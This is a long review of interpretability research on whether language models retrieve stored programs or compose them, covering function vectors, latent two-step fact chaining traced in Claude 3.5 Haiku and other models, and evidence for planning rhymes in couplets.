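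In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, although this would not explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

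They also consider another explanation, that these heads still do induction along with other jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is more divided. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some function-vector heads write the task into the residual stream and others suppress it.

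### A store of programs

These results suggest that the examples select a procedure, the vector identifies it, and later layers run it on whatever input is present. This is very close to Chollet's picture of a key that selects a stored program, with the vector as the key. Function vectors are good evidence against verbatim recall, since one vector works for many words and in many kinds of sentence, but they are not evidence against a store of programs. The procedure itself may also be a lookup, because a model can name the capital of France only if it has memorized it.

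In at least one artificial setting, such vectors are clearly part of a retrieval mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. In networks that had memorized the processes, the task vector recorded which one had probably produced the sequence, and did not directly encode the sequence's statistics. These networks resemble the retriever that Raventós and colleagues used as a comparison in their study of regression.

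Researchers need to test inputs unlike those in training, new combinations of procedures, and new tasks to distinguish a store of programs from something more flexible. The experiments with function vectors do little to test unfamiliar inputs. They change the sentence around a word, but the words are mostly common, and the model has probably seen their antonyms and translations many times.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides better evidence on new combinations. When researchers combine vectors by arithmetic, the later layers can carry out two operations together, but the researchers have chosen the combination. In this paper, the model has to combine the operations itself. The examples are sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 4 + 3 = 8. A group of attention heads writes a "+1" function at the equals sign, with each head contributing a different part of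 it. These heads are not the ones that Todd and colleagues identified. Addition and adding one are both familiar, but text that consistently combines them in this way must be rare. This counts against the claim in Chollet's textbook that language models cannot compose the functions they have stored, but not against the claim that they store functions.

### What a single vector leaves out

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like one example made by blending all the examples in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) similarly finds that a function vector is close to a sum of vectors from the separate examples, with more weight on the informative ones.

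If the vector is only one blended example, it should be unable to represent some tasks. In a simplified transformer without softmax, one example gives a rule of the form $W = y x^{\mathsf T}$. This is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie on a single line. Dong and colleagues prove that such a matrix cannot turn $x$ into $y$ and also turn $y$ back into $x$, except in two special cases. Since $x$ and $y$ are both outputs, they lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

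$$Wx = cx \quad\text{and}\quad Wy = c\,Wx = c^2x.$$

The second result has to equal $x$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

They tested this prediction in Llama 7B with tasks that run in both directions, such as changing small letters to capitals and capitals to small letters in the same prompt.

| Task | One way: examples | One way: vector | Both ways: examples | Both ways: vector |
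|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters to capitals | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but its accuracy on capitalization was close to chance. Antonyms were an exception, with 83% accuracy from examples and 73% from the vector. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the special case where $y = -x$. If they are right, the argument from antonyms rules out a fixed shift but not another very simple operation, flipping the sign.

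The proof can't apply exactly to a real language model. Task vectors handle capitals well, but a rank-one matrix could not generally give Paris for France and Rome for Italy, because its outputs all lie on one line. The tests are stronger evidence. The model swapped letters perfectly when given examples but only about half the time when given the vector, so it must have been using something in the examples that the vector did not contain.

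Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for usable vectors at different points in the prompt in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. For the most part, they found usable vectors only at the colon just before an answer. Vectors from other punctuation and labels restored almost no accuracy on most tasks, although a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these positions. The models apparently assemble the working representation just before an answer and do not maintain it between answers.

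Some tasks did not fit into one vector. When the task was to count colours or fruits in a short list, the models improved with more examples, but even after 32 the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. When an answer had several parts that required different tasks, the vector covered only the first part. Representations of the later parts formed at the commas between the parts, and inserting those representations alone did not restore the whole task. Li and colleagues caution that they changed one token and one layer at a time, so they could have missed representations spread over several places.

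Negation causes similar problems. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope, the part it negates, is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B for two tasks, finding the negation word and finding its scope. On sentences that the models handled correctly with ten examples, the best vectors for the negation word worked about 80 to 90% of the time. The best vectors for the scope worked between 0 and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

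Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble recognizing a task that involves extracting several words, or may not have learned what scope is. Even with examples, the models identified the negation word in only 62 to 64% of all sentences, about the same as a simple baseline. If a model hasn't learned a procedure, a vector probably can't trigger it.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

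Examples in a prompt can help a model recognize a task it already knows or teach it a new one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these effects by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. In one version, they assigned the labels at random, so a film review might be labeled "positive" regardless of what it said. The model could still recognize that the task was to judge sentiment, but could learn nothing from how reviews and labels were paired. In another, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all other hints about the task, so the model had to learn from the pairings.

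With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and more examples brought little improvement. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with normal labels. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

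Large models can therefore learn a pairing they have never seen. But only the labels were new in this experiment. A model that learns to write "1" for good reviews and "0" for bad ones still relies on what it learned in training about good and bad reviews. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition.

Task recognition and task learning seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with more competition were worse at in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for each. Removing the recognition heads made models fail to recognize the task, whereas removing the learning heads mainly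 lowered accuracy. The paper classes task vectors as a form of task recognition.

That classification fits most of the function vector experiments, because antonyms, capitals, plurals and translations are tasks a model meets many times in training. The experiments show that a model can turn examples into a reference to a procedure it already has, but not that it can build a new one. If models can do this from a prompt, the evidence is more likely to come from tasks such as the two-way letter swap and counting, where the examples help a great deal and a single vector fails to replace them.

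## Circuit tracing in deployed models: chaining facts without writing them down

Giving an antonym or a capital takes one stored procedure. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity, the unstated answer that links the two facts. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Texas" and then read it back, but a model that has to answer at once must either find and use the bridge entity within a single forward pass or rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Chollet argues in his textbook that language models can't compose the functions they have stored, so finding that a model goes through Texas internally would be evidence against his claim.

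### How researchers make an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question, as they did for 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of units called features. They train it to reproduce the layers' output while keeping few features active at once. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages that activate it.

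The substitute only approximates the original model. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

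The graph shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. With attention fixed, the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the influences on a feature gives its total input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It then contributes 2, and if everything else contributes 0.5, Dallas is the main reason that Texas is active. Error terms also influence features, but the graph can't show what influenced the error terms.

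Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the parts that most affect the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but cuts the explained share of behaviour by only 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand. Because the resulting graph describes the substitute, they test it on the original model. They suppress or activate groups of features and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

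### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features promote "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

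To change the bridge entity from Texas to California, the researchers first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps worked too, though the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

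A memorized answer to the whole question would not depend on Texas in this way. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku has the shortcut too. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, oversimplifies by leaving out the shortcut and describing the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributed before anyone intervened.

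### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In other cases, the error terms hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request for malware, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms.

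The graphs also don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It misses the step an induction head would perform, matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

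Intervention tests are a fairly coarse check on this. A change to the corrected substitute has much the same effect on the next layer as it does in the original model, but the effects diverge over later layers.

Several groups have since reproduced the method on small open models. In their part of a joint overview of that work, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. The features can also break up geometric structure. For addition, they show lookup tables where other methods find a helix, so the graphs may make a computation look more like retrieval than it is.

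### Ruling out shortcuts

Earlier work suggested that such chains were far from universal. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) covers 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types, such as one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The researchers checked, among other things, whether mentioning the song made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally. Up to 23% of the types showed strong evidence of two-step reasoning, meaning it occurred in more than 80% of cases.

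A right answer is weaker evidence of chaining than an internal trace, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin, and a model could associate the two without using Texas. Stricter tests leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. On one such test, the best models of late 2024 combined facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the entity linking the facts was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" If these models had a general method for combining facts, it didn't work for all facts.

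Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, so they can't be sure they have ruled out every shortcut. Testing with invented facts avoids this problem.

### Joining invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the two facts about a couple were always in separate documents. For 450 couples, the training also included two-step questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with their answers. They then asked the models the same kind of question about 243 other couples.

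The models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models the researchers could check, the right answer was no more probable than one taken at random from another question.

One possible reason is the order in which the network stores the facts. A forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones, and the model still failed. Training it to represent the spouse internally didn't help either.

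The models did succeed at least some of the time when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. Success with facts from the same training document is weaker evidence that the models combined them, because the models may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

In the most informative experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional woman named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen liked Scala best of all programming languages, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. It had learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly, well above chance. It gave the second fact correctly only about 65% of the time, which limited its accuracy on the two-step questions. No training text linked Nadia to Odersky, so Llama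 can't have retrieved that answer ready-made.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why models can combine a new fact with a familiar one but not with another new one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mechanism that may explain this. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-step questions, which used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

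After long training, the network could answer new combinations of the facts it had practised combining. It also improved on questions where only the first fact was one it had not practised combining, but it stayed near chance when the second fact was. This matches Llama's success with Nadia and Scala if Llama had practised using facts about Scala as a second step while training on ordinary text, which seems likely.

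For the fictional couple, the explanation is that when the question is where Hay was born, the model's lower layers fetch "Showing" and the upper layers only convert it into an output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers fetch Hay, and the upper layers then have to look up the birthplace. They can't, because the lower layers did that lookup when the model learned the fact.

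Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used a linear map to predict the final layer's activations from those of the fifth layer. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer that is already there, but much worse for two-step questions. Second, they trained only the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts from internal representations, without any more two-step questions. Accuracy on the combinations that had failed rose substantially, which is good evidence that the upper layers were the obstacle.

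They also built a looped network, in which activations pass through the same four layers twice. The network can look up anything on the second pass that it can look up on the first.

| Facts the network had practised combining | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | Some improvement late in training | 97% |
| Only the first | Near chance | 97% |
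| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

A looped network of the same type, tested on real facts in ordinary sentences, scored 79% when it had practised only the first fact and 66% when it had practised neither.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even sharper limit in standard networks. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in two-step statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. With the best of nine training mixtures, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-step questions about these people that it had not seen in fine-tuning. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, it correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions but 1% of two-step questions,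 and no mixture raised the two-step figure above 2%.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the two-step statements taught the models associations about particular people instead of a reusable method, which fits the retrieval view well. Some of the 76% may even be recall, since the model had probably seen many of those two-step facts during pretraining. But the people without two-step statements had friends and enemies only among themselves, so neither fact in a question about them had ever been combined with another. This is the hardest of Zhang and colleagues' four conditions, and their looped network mostly succeeded at it. The need for exposure to combined facts seems to be a limitation of standard transformers trained in the standard way, not of neural networks in general.

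Scale may also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's birth year by way of another person. After general-purpose training on up to a trillion tokens, most models stayed near random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter models' advantage.

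### What newer models can do

The leading models are much larger and do much better. A question set from January 2026 mostly uses numbers to link unrelated subjects. For example, a model must name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to associate Tesla with radon, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct shortcut. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

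| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None of the models did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got these scores when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are unrelated to the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. There is a small chance that its scores are too high, because users can't switch off its reasoning completely and some of it might have gone unreported.

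Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on these questions. So although it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, it either had no general ability to chain facts or could chain only very familiar ones.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found a similar trend across 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the benchmarks test plain recall, so the trend does not measure reasoning alone.

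OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further in chaining facts without writing them down. One series of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the namesake of an airport, which the questions identified in increasingly indirect ways. Each model answered each question 20 or 50 times, with no reasoning tokens recorded.

| How the question identified the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
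|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| It serves the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a model that just favoured that answer should have done about equally well on each. But Astra did worse with each added step, as it would if it had to work through the steps in order. The few questions were handmade and were chosen because they were instructive, so the percentages don't measure Astra's general ability.

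Astra is also a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that looping could explain the improvement, since it gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, or whether Astra represents each bridge entity the way Haiku represented Texas.

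### Two retrievals joined end to end

A defender of the retrieval view can accept almost all of this and still call what Haiku did retrieval. Haiku had memorized that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and it looked up one fact and then the other.

This describes the two facts fairly but leaves out how the model got from one to the other. The prompt never mentioned Texas, so Haiku had to produce it and then use it to select the second fact. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, the second lookup returned Sacramento. This is the same kind of test as overwriting 1147 inside a model solving 37x + 118 = 1265. Haiku passed it, so the claim that language models can't chain stored functions is wrong for at least this question.

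It is harder to tell whether Haiku had also stored the way of joining them. Ordinary text contains many cities, states and capitals, and a model could learn "find the state, then its capital" as a single routine with a blank for the city. The swap would work just as well if Haiku used such a routine. The routine would be a template in Chollet's sense, although one that computes an intermediate result.

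The invented facts show that the joined answer need not be stored, since no text could have given Llama the link from Nadia to Odersky. The experiments on small networks show that the model often does need to store a version of the second fact that its upper layers can use. Those networks can apply the method of joining to new pairs of facts, but only if training has put the second fact in the right place. Human reasoning is much more flexible, since someone who learns where Hay was born can usually use that fact as either the first or the second step.

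The questions that link Tesla to radon are better evidence that newer models have a flexible method, because training text probably did not combine ages at death with atomic numbers often enough for models to learn that pairing as a separate routine. But the models' developers may have trained them on similar puzzles, and the facts are old and familiar, so the models may have stored them in several usable forms.

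A stronger test is whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately. If it learned about Russ's marriage from one document and Hay's birthplace from another, and had never used either fact as a step in anything else, it could not have stored the answer or practised the combination. To answer correctly, it would need a general way to use one fact to look up another. A defender of the retrieval view could still say that the model learned this method from its training text, but not that it depended on having stored the particular chain. Balesni and colleagues' models failed this test in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues' looped network passed a version of it with artificial facts. Running the test on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and then replacing its internal representation of Hay with that of someone else, would show much more than another score on familiar facts.

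## Circuit tracing and patching: choosing a later word in advance

When Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred that Dallas is in Texas, it used the result immediately to produce the next word. To plan ahead, a model must instead represent a word several tokens before writing it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line determines the sound of a word that comes much later. A system that only continues familiar word sequences doesn't need to plan for that word, because it can choose each word from the words before it and select a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

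### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph linked "rabbit" to features active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with cues from sound and topic combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

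When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as its end. In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, so Haiku seems to have written "like a" partly to lead up to "rabbit".

The researchers also suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" from another poem, repeating this at each token. The intervention changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't rhyme with "light".

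Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or their method may have missed the relevant features.

A newer model shows signs of the same behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Like a probe, such a description can't show by itself that the model uses the information it describes.

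### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early representation causes the model to write a particular word or idea later. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Haiku's early "rabbit" features did both, since they affected the last word and the "like a" that led up to it.

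Forward planning alone is a weak result. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the model didn't choose that word to lead to "Austin". Backward planning requires forward planning, because a model can't choose the words in between to suit a later word it hasn't yet represented.

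Predicting a later word from a model's activations is even weaker evidence that the model chose the word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

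### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They changed the rhyme by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations at one token. To get from "-ick" to "-ain", the vector is

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar x_{\text{ain}} - \bar x_{\text{ick}}),$$

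where each $\bar x$ is the average activation at that position over 85 first lines with the given rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured a line ending in "enduring every trick". With the vector, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. Steering on the line break, where Haiku's planning features were, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

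To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, deleted the last word and hid the first line. They asked each model to fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the line to lead to a rhyme in "-ick", it should still tend to fill in such a word. All the models did so more often than chance, and lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

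Similarly, in question answering, steering a model from one noun to another also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left if there had been seven and four were lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" instead of "are" 93% of the time, and it then wrote "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" in the prompt themselves, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed something about the number as well as the verb, although it rarely did so for the other prompts.

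Most of these models probably prepare a sound in a couplet, rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "light" rather than the rhyming word "night". This changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

### Planning and model size in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using features much like those in Haiku's attribution graphs. Their simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

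The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is the default. On a similar task that required subtraction and a choice between "is" and "are", small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not influence the verb.

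In the couplets, however, the largest model showed little sign of preparing a rhyme when it began the second line, though it found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and get the rhyme sound from there.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete both. The new rhyme was about equally likely after either line, so the changed words had not helped produce it.

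They did find possible planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated features like this one in ordinary stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the feature's word. Even the largest model did so in only about 10% of cases.

### Where the rhyme is readable and where it is used

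*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to predict the rhyming word a model was going to write. In the largest model of each family, they did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. On general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

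For the patching, they used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One of the altered second lines ended "someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at once.

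| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could find the coming rhyme there, but changing that information hardly affected the poem. Attention may have copied details of the first line to the line break without the model later using them to choose the rhyme.

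In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, where patching the line break began to change it. Patching the line break at the best single layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time. The uncertainty range is wide, 48 to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break, and patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

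### Why the conclusions differ

Maar and colleagues found planning in every model, Hanna and Ameisen found half of it in couplets, and Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in one model out of 14. The difference between steering and patching explains little of this disagreement. Steering could have effects that patching wouldn't, because it uses an exaggerated average over many lines instead of a single natural set of activations. But when Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering on the largest model of each family, again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break. Maar and colleagues got the same result for that model.

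The position of the intervention matters more. A model that plans nothing could still choose its rhyme at the end of the second line by using its representation of the first line's last word. Changing that representation from "brick" to something closer to "pain" would then change the rhyme. An intervention that succeeds at that word therefore doesn't establish that the model had chosen anything in advance. Maar and colleagues count such a success as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui say that the model is conditioning on the rhyme word. The line break is a better place to test for planning because it contains no rhyme word of its own.

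The case for planning in the other models thus depends on the words in between, and the three studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues hid the first line and tested whether the second line still pointed to its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, so the rhyme features could supply the ending whatever the preceding words were, which could hide a weak effect of those words. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. A small amount of backward planning in many models would be compatible with all three sets of results.

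Studies of smaller models also suggest that whether a model is found to plan can depend on the criterion used. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) required a feature that pointed to one specific later word. Suppressing that feature early also had to change the next word, change something in between and remove the later word. Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. Sound and theme seemed to combine only at the end, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Haiku. On some programming tasks, the same model met the conditions. Just before it wrote a comma in a sorting command, a feature already pointed to the "1" that would later select the second item of each pair. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket without ever writing the "1".

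Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, activating a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme did not change to match. Replacing the whole state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on which models have Haiku's mechanism, since Haiku is much larger.

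### Is an early rhyme just a strong association?

The retrieval view can explain much of this as Haiku filling in a template, starting from the last word. Human poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line, so a network that guesses the rhyme early will predict the middle of the line better. Training rewards it for learning that "grab it" and a carrot make "rabbit" a likely ending. Haiku's graph looks much like such an association, with a sound leading to a short list of words that share it. The words before the rhyme could come from associations too. "Verdant green" and "in the night" are stock phrases, and Hanna and Ameisen suspect that larger models plan for a word partly by favouring phrases that end in it.

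The account still requires abandoning the idea that each word simply continues the ones before it. The "green" experiment is also some evidence against the account, because the researchers chose the target, and nothing in a line about moonlight suggests ending the next line with "green". Haiku had to find words that suited both. It often did, but some results were awkward, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

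Planning would be much harder to explain as association if the model chose the later word by checking whether a sensible line could end in it. Suppose the prompt adds an unusual rule that no sensible line ending in "rabbit" can satisfy. A model that plans in this sense would switch from "rabbit" to "habit" before writing the first word of the line, even though "rabbit" is still the stronger association. Lindsey and colleagues found both candidates active at once, but did not test whether Haiku compares the lines that would lead to them. The chess network whose first move depended on its own later move comes somewhat closer to this kind of planning, because a good first move in chess depends on what can follow it.

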